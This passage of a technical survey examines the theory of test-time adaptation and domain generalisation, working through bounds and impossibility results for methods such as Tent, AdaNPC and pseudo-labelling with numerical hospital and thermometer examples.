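The last expression is smallest at $\eta=\varepsilon/(\beta G^2)$, where it equals $\ell_{\text{main}}(\theta)-\varepsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$. One step of that size therefore lowers the main loss by at least $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta G^2)$. With $\beta=G=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, a step size of 0.1 lowers the loss by at least 0.005.

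Sun and colleagues also assume that the main loss is convex, which is false for deep networks, but this derivation doesn't use convexity. A convex loss never falls below its tangent, so under their assumption, if the inner product is negative, every gradient descent step on the second task, however short, raises the main loss.

The other assumptions are also doubtful for deep networks. Their gradients can grow without limit as the weights grow, and many networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite $G$ and $\beta$ hold everywhere. The proof needs these bounds only along the short path of the update, but nobody knows their values there either. The step size also depends on $\varepsilon$, which the learner has to guess. If the learner takes a step of 0.1, which suits an inner product of 0.1, but the inner product is really 0.01, the first inequality allows the main loss to rise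 by 0.004. Most importantly, computing $g_{\text{main}}$ takes the true label, so someone with only unlabelled images can't check whether the theorem applies to them.

When labels are available, the condition predicts improvement well. Sun and colleagues computed the average inner product for a deep network on 75 test sets, covering 15 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. Its correlation with the improvement in test error was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. All 75 sets are artificially degraded copies of ordinary images, so they don't show whether the gradients would agree at a hospital with different patients. The second task can also be uninformative. In video frames of aeroplanes, black margins often revealed the rotation angle, and even people often can't tell whether a plane in the sky is the right way up. Test-time training left accuracy on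 aeroplanes at 70.2% but raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%.

### Making predictions more confident

Test-time training changes how the model is trained, so a hospital that receives a finished model cannot use it. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) uses only the finished model and the test inputs. Its proxy loss is the entropy of the model's predictions, $H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. For two classes, a prediction of 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and one of 60% to 40% has 0.67, so lowering the entropy makes the model more confident.

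Tent changes the model only in its normalisation layers. Each of these standardises a signal $u$ inside the network and then rescales it:

$$u'=a\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}+b$$

In an ordinary trained network, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the signal's mean and standard deviation on the source data, and $a$ and $b$ are learned weights. Tent discards the source values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and recomputes them from each test batch. After predicting the batch's labels, it takes one gradient step to reduce the average entropy of those predictions, changing only $a$ and $b$. The updated weights take effect from the next batch. They make up less than 1% of the model. Wang and colleagues keep the other weights fixed because they are the only record of the source data, and in their experiments updating every weight never improved on the unadapted model.

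Recomputing $\mu$ can remove a shift in the signal, but it also reacts to a change in class frequencies. Suppose that a signal averages 2 in positive cases and $-2$ in negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and that the network calls a case positive if the signal is above 0. If a new scanner adds 1 to every signal and the classes are equally common, recomputing $\mu$ removes the shift completely. If the scanner stays the same but 90% of the cases are now positive, the batch mean is 1.6, and subtracting it lowers the average for positive cases to 0.4. The network then misses 34% of positive cases, up from 2%.

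With two classes and a score $s$, let the probability of the positive class be $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative of the entropy with respect to the score is $-s\,p(1-p)$, so a small step to reduce the entropy on one case pushes its score away from zero. The inner product of the entropy gradient and the main loss gradient is therefore positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. This means the gradient condition from test-time training holds only for right predictions. Adapting to a single case makes the model more confident in its prediction, whether or not it is right. Any correction has to come from other cases in the batch, through the shared weights.

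A simple example of such a correction leaves out the recomputed mean and adapts only a single weight $b$, which shifts every score. Half of the cases are positive and score 2, and the rest are negative and score $-2$. A new scanner adds 1, so the scores become 3 and $-1$. Reducing the entropy of the negative cases, which are now less certain, lowers $b$ with a gradient of size 0.20, while reducing the entropy of the positive cases raises $b$ with a gradient of size 0.14. Repeated steps therefore lower $b$ until the scores are back at 2 and $-2$. If the scanner adds 3 instead, the scores are 5 and 1, so the model calls every case positive. Both groups' gradients now raise $b$, and the entropy falls towards zero while half of the predictions stay wrong.

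Wang and colleagues found that Tent can lower or raise a model's error. When a model trained on photographs of house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, it raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the change in entropy had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the change in the loss, so a large fall in entropy is weak evidence of a large gain.

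Later methods are designed to learn only from correct predictions. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA updates only on inputs whose predictions have entropy below a threshold, and SAR optimises for weights around which the entropy changes little. A threshold helps if confident predictions are more often right than uncertain ones in the new domain. In the example with scores of 5 and 1, it would keep the correct positive cases and drop the misclassified negative ones, but the correct cases would still increase $b$.

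### A bound with the adaptivity gap in it

Zhang and colleagues, whose four clouds of points showed how aligned features can fail, offer a bound that they present as a reason to adapt. They assume that each source domain $j$ has a fixed labelling rule $f_j$ and the target a rule $f_T$. Their adaptivity gap is the error that a source domain's true rule would make in the target. For any predictor $f$ and any weights $\pi_j\ge0$ that add up to 1,

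$$L_T(f)\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^n\pi_j\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_j}\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_j(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne f_j(x)\}\right]+\sum_{j=1}^n\pi_j\Pr_{x\sim T}\big[f_j(x)\ne f_T(x)\big]$$

where $p_T$ and $p_j$ are the densities of the inputs in the target and in source $j$. The proof is short. If $f$ is wrong on a target input, then either $f$ differs from $f_j$ there or $f_j$ differs from $f_T$. The density ratio $p_T/p_j$ then converts an average over target inputs into one over source inputs, which requires that every target input could also occur in the source.

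Suppose that hospital A's rule is wrong for 5% of the target's patients and hospital B's for 15%, and that the predictor disagrees with A's rule on 4% of them and with B's on 10%. Equal weights give a bound of 17%, and putting all the weight on A gives 9%. But finding the best weights requires knowing the two gaps, 5% and 15%, which depend on the target's labels.

The gap term contains only the true rules $f_j$ and $f_T$, so updating the predictor on test data can't shrink it. Only a different choice of weights can. Zhang and colleagues defend retraining by assuming that a classifier trained on source $j$ is nearly the same as $f_j$, and replacing $f_j$ with the classifier in the gap. The gap then becomes the classifier's own target error, which is what the bound was meant to limit. The assumption also fails once retraining moves the classifier away from $f_j$.

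They also treat the density ratio as a constant. Because both densities integrate to 1, that constant must be 1, so they are in effect assuming that the inputs have the same distribution in the target as in every source. Without this assumption, the density-weighted source error can be far larger than the ordinary source error that their method minimises.

The choice of weights is the part of the method that follows from the bound. Zhang and colleagues train one classifier per source domain on top of shared features, and for each test input they give more weight to the classifiers with lower entropy. The bound's proof allows the weights to vary from input to input. But low entropy is only a guess at which source rule is right, and the guess can be wrong on their own four-cloud example. If the two source classifiers are logistic and equally steep, the one trained on the right-hand cloud is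 more confident about every point on the left, because those points are further from its boundary. Choosing the more confident classifier then assigns label 1 everywhere, which is wrong for half of the points. Weighting by confidence did better on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with 86.6% accuracy against 81.2% for equal weights. Zhang and colleagues describe the algorithm as mostly heuristic.

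### Adding test cases to a memory

A model can also adapt without gradient steps. *AdaNPC* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) stores the features and labels of the source examples in a memory. For a new input, the model finds the $k$ stored examples with the most similar features and predicts a label by a vote weighted by similarity. If the prediction is confident enough, the new input's features and predicted label join the memory. The weights stay fixed, apart from an optional normalisation layer, so the model doesn't lose what it learned from the source domains.

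The error bounds for AdaNPC depend on how far away the nearest stored examples are. A strong density condition requires that at least a share $c$ of any small ball around a target input lies where source examples occur, and that their density there is at least $\mu_{\min}$. If the features have $d$ dimensions and $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1, a ball of radius $r$ has a source probability of at least $c\,\mu_{\min}v_dr^d$. Among $N$ source examples, we then expect at least $2k$ in a ball of radius

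$$r=\left(\frac{2k}{c\,\mu_{\min}v_dN}\right)^{1/d}$$

and the chance of finding fewer than $k$ is at most $e^{-k/4}$. The first bound limits the target error by the error on the nearby source examples, a constant times $r$, and the smallest total error that any one predictor can have on those examples and the target. A radius that shrinks with $N$ has replaced the distance between the whole source and target distributions, which doesn't shrink however much data the learner collects. But with 100 feature dimensions, ten times as many source examples reduce $r$ by only about 2%.

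A further bound limits the excess error, which is the model's target error minus the lowest possible one. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the vote can differ from the true probability of a positive label in the target. The vote can then mislead the model only where the true probability is within $\Delta$ of one half, and a mistake there costs at most $2\Delta$ in expected error. If the share of such borderline inputs is at most $B\Delta^s$ for some constants $B$ and $s$, the excess error is at most $2B\Delta^{1+s}$. With $\Delta=0.1$ and $B=s=1$, that is 2%. Assuming that the true probability changes smoothly with the features, and taking $k$ proportional to $\ln N$, Zhang and colleagues find that $\Delta$ is at most of order

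$$\left(\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)^{1/4}+\left(\frac{\ln N}{cN}\right)^{1/d}+C_{\text{ada}}$$

where the terms cover the randomness of a vote among $k$ examples, the distance to those examples and the difference between the labelling rules. $C_{\text{ada}}$ is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of a positive label at any target input.

The guarantee is weak even when the source and target share the same labelling rule. For a million source examples, the leading term is about 0.52 before any constants, and a $\Delta$ of one half or more rules nothing out. $C_{\text{ada}}$ is zero under covariate shift, but it was 0.8 between the two domains whose labels followed opposite rules, and its size can't be determined from the memory. The test cases that AdaNPC adds lie close to later test cases, which reduces the distance, but their labels are votes among earlier entries.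 If the target has a different rule, the memory fills up with target inputs labelled by the source rule.

Several recent methods use a cache of test images to adapt CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. For each class, the cache holds a few images whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and a new image replaces the one with the highest entropy if its own is lower. In *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found that an earlier cache method, TDA, gained more on test collections where images of one class had similar features, such as satellite pictures, than on those where the features were spread out, such as aircraft models. The correlation between this similarity and the gain was above 0.8. This fits the theory of nearest-neighbour votes,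 which requires neighbours to share a label. Chen and colleagues therefore add a second cache, which admits an image only if it is also closer to the centre of its predicted class than the image it replaces.

### Matching correlations without the source data

Some domain adaptation methods match the correlations between features in the target data to those in the source data, but a hospital that receives a finished model usually has no source data. You, Lu and Huang (2025), in *Test-time Correlation Alignment*, use the test inputs with the most certain predictions as a stand-in for the source data. They compute the covariance matrix of these inputs' features, then linearly transform all the test features so that their covariance matches it. The model's weights don't change, and the procedure took 0.6% of the computing time of the best competing method.

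Their argument has two parts. The target error of a predictor fitted to the source is at most the error of the best predictor for the target, plus a term of order

$$\sqrt{\|\mu_S-\mu_T\|^2+\|\Sigma_S-\Sigma_T\|^2}$$

plus a sampling term and twice $\lambda$, the smallest total error that any predictor can have on both domains. Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the means and covariances of the features. The distance between $\Sigma_T$ and $\Sigma_S$ is at most the distance from $\Sigma_T$ to the stand-in covariance, which the transformation removes, plus the distance from the stand-in to $\Sigma_S$. To limit the latter distance, You and colleagues use the same density condition as AdaNPC and assume that the final layers are nearly linear over short distances. Their limit grows with the model's uncertainty about the selected inputs, which anyone can compute, and with its number of errors on them,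 which takes labels. They expect few errors because, in earlier studies, more certain predictions were more often right.

The bound on the target error also needs an assumption that the theorem doesn't list. Two distributions can have the same mean and covariance and still be very different. Suppose a feature is always $-1$ or 1 in the source, while in the target it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise $-2$ or 2, equally often. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Two predictors might agree everywhere except at 0, and a learner can't tell from the source data which of them is right there. If one is right everywhere, $\lambda$ is zero and, with unlimited source data, so is the bound, yet the learner may have picked the one that is wrong on three quarters of the target. Assuming Gaussian features would rule this out, since the mean and covariance then determine the whole distribution.

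### How wrong the model's own labels are

Other methods train the model on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels. In *Selective Label Enhancement Learning for Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) allow a pseudo-label to contain several classes. If each of the model's probabilities is within $\tau/2$ of the true one for the target, a class that scores more than $\tau$ below the top class can't be the most likely class, because the errors in the two scores add up to at most $\tau$. With $\tau=0.3$ and predicted probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the method rules out the last class and trains the model to put its probability on the other two. It gradually lowers $\tau$ as more test batches arrive, assuming that the model is becoming more accurate. The unlabelled data can't confirm this, and if the assumption is false, lowering $\tau$ turns more wrong guesses into single-class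 labels.

Hu and colleagues prove two bounds. One shows that the target error falls as more target examples join the training batch, but it assumes that every example in the batch has its true label, so it doesn't cover updating on unlabelled data. It is also vacuous at their batch size of 128, where one term is about 1.6 at $\delta=0.05$ even for a class of VC dimension 1.

The other bound deals with wrong labels directly. For a test input, let $q$ be the list of class probabilities that the method supplies as a label and $p$ the true list for the target. With $c$ classes and a loss of at most $M$, the model's risk on the target is at most its average loss on the pseudo-labels, plus a sampling term that shrinks as test data accumulate, plus

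$$M\sqrt c\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|q-p\|_2\big]$$

This term compares the expected losses under $p$ and $q$. Their difference is the sum over classes of $p_j-q_j$ times the loss for class $j$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the Euclidean norm of $p-q$ times the norm of the vector of losses, and the norm of the vector of losses is at most $M\sqrt c$.

If each input has one correct class and a share $w$ of single-class pseudo-labels are wrong, the term equals $Mw\sqrt{2c}$. With seven classes and $M=1$, it exceeds 1 once 27% of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Replacing a right label with a wrong one changes a loss between 0 and $M$ by at most $M$, so the term could be tightened to $Mw$. Cross-entropy, the loss that Hu and colleagues use for single-class pseudo-labels, has no finite $M$ unless something keeps the predicted probabilities away from zero.

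Even in its tighter form, the bound is of little practical use to a hospital. If the model learns to reproduce its pseudo-labels perfectly, the average loss is zero and the bound on the error rate is $w$, apart from the sampling term. Estimating $w$ requires labels from the hospital's own patients.

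## The case that nothing is guaranteed without assumptions about the new domain

Every guarantee so far depends on an assumption that relates the new domain to the old ones, such as random draws from one meta-distribution or a shared labelling rule. Sceptics argue that every learner needs such an assumption. Most of their proofs construct two situations in which the learner receives the same data but the correct predictions are opposite, so any learner must fail in at least one.

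### When covariate shift is not enough

The bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in *A theory of learning from different domains* can guarantee a low target error when two quantities are small: the divergence $\Delta$ between the inputs of the two domains, and $\lambda$, the lowest total error that one predictor can have on both. Many methods assume covariate shift instead. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption cannot replace either condition for any learner, however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data it has.

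A thermometer example illustrates their construction. Two hospitals record temperatures between 36 and 38 degrees to a thousandth of a degree. The source hospital's readings always end in an odd digit and the target's in an even one, and each hospital's 1,000 possible readings are equally likely. Everyone at the source is healthy. At the target, either everyone is ill or everyone is healthy. The hypothesis class consists of rules that call a patient ill above some cut-off temperature.

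Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no reading occurs at both hospitals. The divergence is only 0.001, since any range of temperatures contains at most one more reading from one hospital than from the other. But the learner's data are the same whether the target's patients are ill or healthy. Any prediction is right in one case and wrong in the other, so a predictor's error rates in the two cases add up to 1. In at least one case, it is therefore wrong at least half the time. This is consistent with the earlier bound, because $\lambda$ is at least 0.999 if the target's patients are ill. Letting each hospital produce a few of the other's readings would not help if they were too rare to appear in the learner's sample.

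The same argument applies to a rule for choosing how to adapt a model. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (2026) proves that if two equally likely situations produce identical unlabelled evidence but require different updates, any such rule is wrong at least half the time on average.

A small $\lambda$ is not enough either if the divergence is large. Suppose a blood measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the source hospital, where patients are ill below 0.97, healthy between 0.97 and 0.99, and ill again above 0.99. All the target's patients are above 0.99. The learner must now choose a cut-off and call every patient below it ill. A cut-off of 1 is wrong for 2% of the source's patients and calls every target patient ill. A cut-off of 0.97 is wrong for 1% and calls every target patient healthy. If the target's patients are all ill or all healthy, one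 of these cut-offs is right for all of them, so $\lambda$ is at most 2% in both cases. If the two hospitals' readings above 0.99 alternate as the thermometers' did, covariate shift also holds, and the learner still cannot tell which cut-off to use.

This example also shows the danger of reweighting, a common method that gives more weight to source patients who resemble the target patients. Plain ERM on the source gives the cut-off of 0.97, while reweighting gives 1 because the source patients above 0.99 are all ill. Reweighting therefore cuts the target error from 100% to 0 if the target patients are also ill, but raises it from 0 to 100% if they are healthy.

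Assuming covariate shift therefore does not improve the worst-case guarantee. When $\Delta$ and $\lambda$ are both small, the earlier bound already applies, and when either is large, covariate shift cannot compensate for it. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, make the much stronger assumptions that the two domains are closely related and that a small class can label the target without error. They found that the total sample the learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of that sample can be unlabelled target data.

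### Rules that agree on everything seen so far

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, show that a small hypothesis class and perfect data are not enough to avoid the problem in these examples. Their input space is infinite, and the learner sees a growing series of finite regions of it, which they call a hierarchy. At each level, the learner receives the correct label of every input in the region. It succeeds if its predictor is right on the whole input space, at that level and all later ones.

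In the example of addition, the inputs are questions such as "Is 58 + 67 = 125?", and level $j$ contains all questions about numbers with at most $j$ digits. Let $C$ be correct addition, and let $F_j$ be a rule that adds correctly when both numbers have at most $j$ digits but drops every carry when either is longer. If the training data are all questions about numbers with up to five digits, $C$ and $F_5$ both fit them perfectly but disagree about most six-digit sums. Yang and colleagues point out that real models often fit five-digit addition perfectly but fail at six digits.

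Suppose the class contains $C$ and all the faulty rules $F_1,F_2,\dots$, and the learner outputs the first rule on that list that fits the data. If the true rule is $F_5$, the learner outputs $C$ until level 6 and $F_5$ from then on. Whichever rule is true, the learner finds it by some level, but no single level is enough for all of them, because $F_{1000}$ and $C$ agree until level 1,001. If the true rule is $C$, the learner is right from the start, but nobody could confirm this from the data, because no finite amount of data excludes every faulty rule.

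Yang and colleagues distinguish four goals, which differ in what the required number of levels may depend on, and prove exactly when each is possible. The last two rows of the table apply to classes with more than two hypotheses.

| The number of levels may depend on | Possible exactly when |
|---|---|
| The true rule and the hierarchy | The class is countable, meaning that a list can contain all its rules |
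| The hierarchy only | The class is finite |
| The true rule only | The input space is finite |
| Neither | The input space is finite |

If the input space is infinite, no guarantee can hold for every hierarchy, even for a class of only three hypotheses. With yes-or-no labels, at least two of the three must agree on each input. There are infinitely many inputs but only three pairs of hypotheses, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. For any number $M$, an adversary can then choose a hierarchy whose first $M$ inputs are all ones on which that pair agrees. The learner sees the same labels whichever of the two is true, so whatever it outputs is wrong for at least one of them.

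$C$ and $F_5$ are such a pair, because they agree on all of the infinitely many sums without carries, such as 111,111 + 222,222. Starting a curriculum with a million of these sums would not separate the two, but ordering sums by length separates them at level 6. The obstacle is the order of the data rather than the complexity of the class, which has only three hypotheses and so a VC dimension of at most 1.

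The obstacle remains even if we allow some error, measured under a fixed distribution that gives every input some probability. Success is easy when the hierarchy is known. If 99% of the sums that a model will meet have at most five digits, any model that gets all of those right has an error rate of at most 1%. But for any class with more than two hypotheses, there is an error rate that no learner can guarantee to get below by a level chosen before the hierarchy is known.

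Random sampling helps only if it can draw inputs on which the hypotheses differ. If the class is finite and the training distribution gives every input some probability, there is a sample size that is enough whatever the true rule is. If the training distribution omits some inputs, there may be no such sample size, even when the distribution covers infinitely many others. Yang and colleagues construct training distributions for which any learner, with any number of examples, has at least a 50% chance of exceeding a fixed error rate for some true rule.

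### When an adversary chooses the hospitals

Dwork and colleagues, in *Rural Readiness*, let an adversary choose whole domains: the source hospitals, which supply labelled patients, and the target, for which the learner initially has no data. Since no absolute guarantee is possible, they ask for a competitive one. They assume that some hypothesis in the class has an error of at most $\alpha$ at every source hospital. They then rule out any hypothesis whose error exceeds a somewhat larger $\beta$ at one or more of the sources. On any target $T$, the learner's predictor $\hat f$ must do about as well as the worst survivor:

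$$L_T(\hat f)\;\le\;\max_{f\ \text{survives}}L_T(f)+\varepsilon$$

Suppose that three hypotheses survive and that their error rates at a rural clinic are 4%, 12% and 30%. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the learner's predictor may have an error rate of up to 31% there, because the source data give no reason to prefer one survivor to another. The guarantee is useful only if the sources are informative enough that every survivor does well at the clinic.

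Any survivor meets this standard, so it is enough for the learner to find one. In the worst case over classes of VC dimension $d$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the total number of labelled source patients that a learner needs for $n$ hospitals is

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta-\alpha)^2}\;n\,\big(d+\ln(1/\delta)\big)$$

For $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$ the fraction is 40, roughly the number of patients needed to tell a 5% error rate from a 10% one. With 50 hospitals and $d+\ln(1/\delta)=100$, the learner needs $40\times50\times100=200{,}000$ labelled patients, or 4,000 from each hospital.

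The number of hospitals multiplies the number of patients the learner needs, because a hypothesis may fail at only one hospital. In Dwork and colleagues' hardest problems, one hypothesis is good at every source, and each of the others is bad at exactly one. At the target, the good hypothesis makes no mistakes and the others are wrong half the time. A hypothesis that fails only at hospital 7 looks as good as the right one in data from the other 49, so the learner can rule it out only with patients from hospital 7. The same is true of every other hospital. The learner needs this many patients even if it has to do well on only one target, which the adversary fixes before the learner draws any data.

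The learner needs far fewer patients if it may accept hypotheses that fail at a share $\gamma$ of the sources. In the formula, $1/\gamma$ then replaces the number of hospitals $n$. With $\gamma=0.1$, the learner needs $40\times10\times100=40{,}000$ patients, even with 500 hospitals, where the strict version needs two million. It now has to exclude only hypotheses that fail at more than 10% of the hospitals, and it soon finds these by sampling patients from randomly chosen hospitals.

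The relaxed guarantee is also weaker, because more hypotheses survive and the worst of them may have a higher error rate. In the hard problems above, each bad hypothesis fails at one hospital in 50, or 2%, so all of them survive and the guarantee allows an error rate of 50%. Dwork and colleagues recommend the relaxed version to someone who believes that a few sources may be anomalous.

Finding a predictor that only has to do well at the 50 known hospitals takes far fewer examples, because the number needed grows with $n+d$ instead of $n\times d$. However, a predictor found that way may not be a survivor, because it may come from outside the class. In that case, its error at the clinic can't be inferred from the survivors' errors there. Dwork and colleagues show that the methods that use fewer examples do meet their standard when $\beta>2\alpha$ and the class contains the majority vote of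 any group of its members.

### What labels from the new domain are worth

A clinic that adopts the model could have some of its own patients diagnosed and give the learner their labels. Dwork and colleagues prove that in the worst case this does not reduce the number of source patients needed until the local sample is large enough to learn from alone. That point is of order

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

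which is 10,000 labelled patients for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the numbers above. With 500 labelled local patients, a learner would still need about 200,000 source patients, and with enough local patients it would need no source data at all. If the survivors make no errors at the clinic, the denominator is $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$, and the point comes at about 1,000.

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, found a similar pattern for one source and one target that share a best classifier in the class. Up to constants, no learner can beat the better of training on the source alone and training on the target alone. Which is better depends on a number $\rho$ that measures how much a small error on the source can grow on the target. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) interprets this as an exchange rate, in which $N$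 source examples are as useful as about $N^{1/\rho}$ target examples. Suppose the classifiers are temperature cut-offs, and source patients become steadily rarer towards the true cut-off, with none at it, while target patients are evenly spread. Then $\rho=2$, and 10,000 source patients locate the cut-off about as precisely as 100 target patients.

Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their setting, the model asks for the labels of a limited number of test inputs and continues training on them. They prove that adding even a few labels tightens the bound on the target error, provided that the learner weights them well. Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that come from the target, and let $w$ be the weight the learner gives them. The target error then exceeds the lowest possible in the class by at most

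$$(1-w)\,A+B\sqrt{\frac{(1-w)^2}{1-s}+\frac{w^2}{s}}$$

where $A$ combines the divergence between source and target, the error of the best joint predictor and a sampling term. $B$ is the usual complexity term, of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ apart from a logarithm. Without target labels the bound is $A+B$. Setting $w=s$ makes the square root equal to 1 and the bound $(1-s)A+B$, which is always lower.

The improvement can be small. With 9,700 source examples, 300 target labels, $d=100$, $\delta=0.05$ and $A=0.5$, the bound falls from 0.95 without the labels to 0.92 with the best weighting, which is still nearly vacuous. More source data can reduce $B$ but not the divergence or the joint error in $A$.

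The two results are compatible because a slightly lower upper bound on every problem does not imply that the hardest problem needs fewer source examples. Gui and colleagues compare two upper bounds for a given source and target, and show that labels lower the bound at least a little. Dwork and colleagues fix a standard and ask how many source examples the hardest problem needs to meet it, up to a constant factor. The two papers also agree about scale, since Gui and colleagues note that their theory needs $N$ to be at least comparable to $d$. In their survey, Niu and colleagues likewise say that the benefit of selected labels depends on the weighting and the budget.

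In experiments, a few labels helped far more than one would expect from these numbers. Gui and colleagues trained a model on photographs, then showed it paintings, cartoons and sketches in turn. Without labels, recomputing the normalisation statistics from test batches gave 54.6% accuracy on the sketches, and Tent with one step per batch gave 44.7%. When Tent also received 300 randomly chosen labels, it reached 64.4%. Gui and colleagues' own method, which requests labels for varied inputs that the model is uncertain about, reached 75.4% with fewer than 300 labels.

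They explain this by assuming that fine-tuning a trained network is like learning from a class with a small $d$, which would also fit the worst-case theory. Ignoring constants, 300 labels alone are enough to learn at $\varepsilon=0.2$ if $d+\ln(1/\delta)$ is 12. But nobody has measured the effective $d$ of fine-tuning in these experiments, and the network itself has a VC dimension far above 300. A simpler possibility is that photographs and sketches of the same objects are a much easier pair of domains than an adversary would choose.

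### Real domains are not adversarial

Defenders of the other positions can accept all these theorems but deny that they describe hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues concede in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that adaptation clearly works in practice, for people and animals as well as machines. They see the challenge as finding assumptions that are precise enough for a proof, strong enough for a guarantee, and plain enough for an expert to judge. They think few of the assumptions in use meet all three requirements.

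No doctor would accept the thermometer example, in which everyone whose temperature ends in an odd digit is healthy and everyone whose temperature ends in an even digit is ill. AdaNPC's bounds assume that the probability of illness changes smoothly with the features. This assumption would rule out the example, because each target patient has source patients whose temperatures differ by only a thousandth of a degree.

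Hanneke and Kpotufe show that divergence bounds can also be too pessimistic. Suppose a measurement is evenly spread between 0 and 2 at the source hospital and between 0 and 1 at the target, and patients at both are ill if it is below ½. The divergence $\Delta$ is ½, because the range 0 to 1 contains all the target's patients and half the source's. Ben-David and colleagues' bound on target error is therefore at least 50%, even for a predictor with no source error. Yet the target error of any cut-off is at most twice its source error, so source data alone can bring it as close to zero as we like. The two hospitals must share the best cut-off, which an expert may be able to judge, but their patients need not be similar.

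For hierarchies, the reply is that the order of the data is usually known. Training on short inputs and testing on long ones, for example, fixes the hierarchy, and useful guarantees then exist for some classes of rules. Yang and colleagues cite a result about rules that a finite automaton can compute. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. If it has at most $q$ states, its answers on all strings of length up to $2q-2$ determine the whole rule. For ten states, that means strings of up to 18 symbols. For some richer classes, however, no computable formula bounds the required length. A bound for one order also does not apply to another, such as training on easy theorems and testing on hard ones.

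Dwork and colleagues' results also support the reply. If the source hospitals and the target are random draws from one meta-distribution, every survivor under the relaxed rule does well at most new hospitals. The share of new hospitals where its error exceeds $\beta$ by more than a small margin is at most $\gamma$ plus terms that shrink as the number of source hospitals grows. The domain shattering dimension determines how fast they shrink. The same learner therefore has an absolute guarantee if the draws are random and a competitive one if they are not. For a fixed $\gamma$, the total number of labelled patients it needs does not grow with the number of hospitals, whereas the standard analysis of min–max ERM requires a fresh sample from each.

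A sceptic can still object that the draws may not be random, in which case no amount of source data will show how unusual a rural clinic is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a response called testable learning, in which the learner receives labelled source data and an unlabelled sample from the target, and must either output a predictor with low risk or reject the sample. The learner need not assume that every shift is harmless, because it can detect a harmful one by testing how far the target's inputs differ from the source's. But a test that uses only inputs cannot detect a hospital with the same kinds of patients and a different labelling rule, so even this approach must assume some link between the source and target labelling rules.

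## When unlabelled test data reveal the right labels

Predictors that take an unlabelled sample from the test domain as input, and models that update on one, can only benefit if the inputs carry some information about the labelling rule. Under a condition given by Blanchard and colleagues, the input distribution fully determines the rule, so that $P(y\mid x)=F(P_X)$ for one fixed map $F$ and every domain that can occur. The best predictor of the form $f(P_X,x)$ then reaches the Bayes risk of every domain, as if it had been fitted to that domain's labels.

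This holds because, for any $P_X$, a predictor can look up the rule $F(P_X)$ and predict the most likely label for each input under that rule. No other predictor can have a lower risk in any domain, so none can have a lower average risk. Any predictor with the same average risk must have the same risk in almost every domain. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this condition is implicit in flow cytometry, because the pathologist draws the boundary after looking only at the patient's cloud of cells.

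The condition is slightly stronger than necessary. Suppose two domains have the same inputs, and the label equals the input 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Predicting that the label equals the input is best in both, although nobody can tell from the inputs whether the error rate is 10% or 30%. *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* considers the choice among a fixed set of updates, one of which is to leave the model alone. It shows that the evidence is enough to identify a best update exactly when one update is best in every situation compatible with that evidence.

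### Identical inputs, opposite labels

The condition fails completely in the following pair of domains. In both, half of the inputs are 1 and half are 0. In domain A the label equals the input 90% of the time, and in domain B it is the opposite of the input 90% of the time. A predictor receives an input and an unlabelled sample of any size. Both have the same distribution in A as in B, so the predictor behaves identically in the two domains. Whatever it answers for a given input, the answer is wrong with probability 0.1 in one domain and 0.9 in the other. Therefore

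$$L_A(f)+L_B(f)=0.1+0.9=1$$

If the domains are equally common, every predictor that isn't told the domain has an average error rate of 50%, while one that is told could reach 10%. More source domains would not help, because they would reveal both rules but not which one applies in the new domain. If the learner had labelled cases from the new domain and picked the rule that fit most of them, its average error rate would be 18% with one case and 12.2% with three.

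When the inputs differ only slightly between domains, unlabelled data help, but a learner needs many of them. Suppose 52% of the inputs are 1 in domain A and 48% in domain B. A learner that knows both domains and uses the majority input value to choose between them picks the right one about 66% of the time with 100 unlabelled inputs, which gives a prediction error rate of 38%. It needs about 2,400 inputs to bring that error rate down to 12%.

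*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets, which list several possible classes and must contain the true one with a stated probability. More unlabelled inputs give a more precise estimate of the input distribution, but they cannot identify the labelling rule without an assumption that links source and target.

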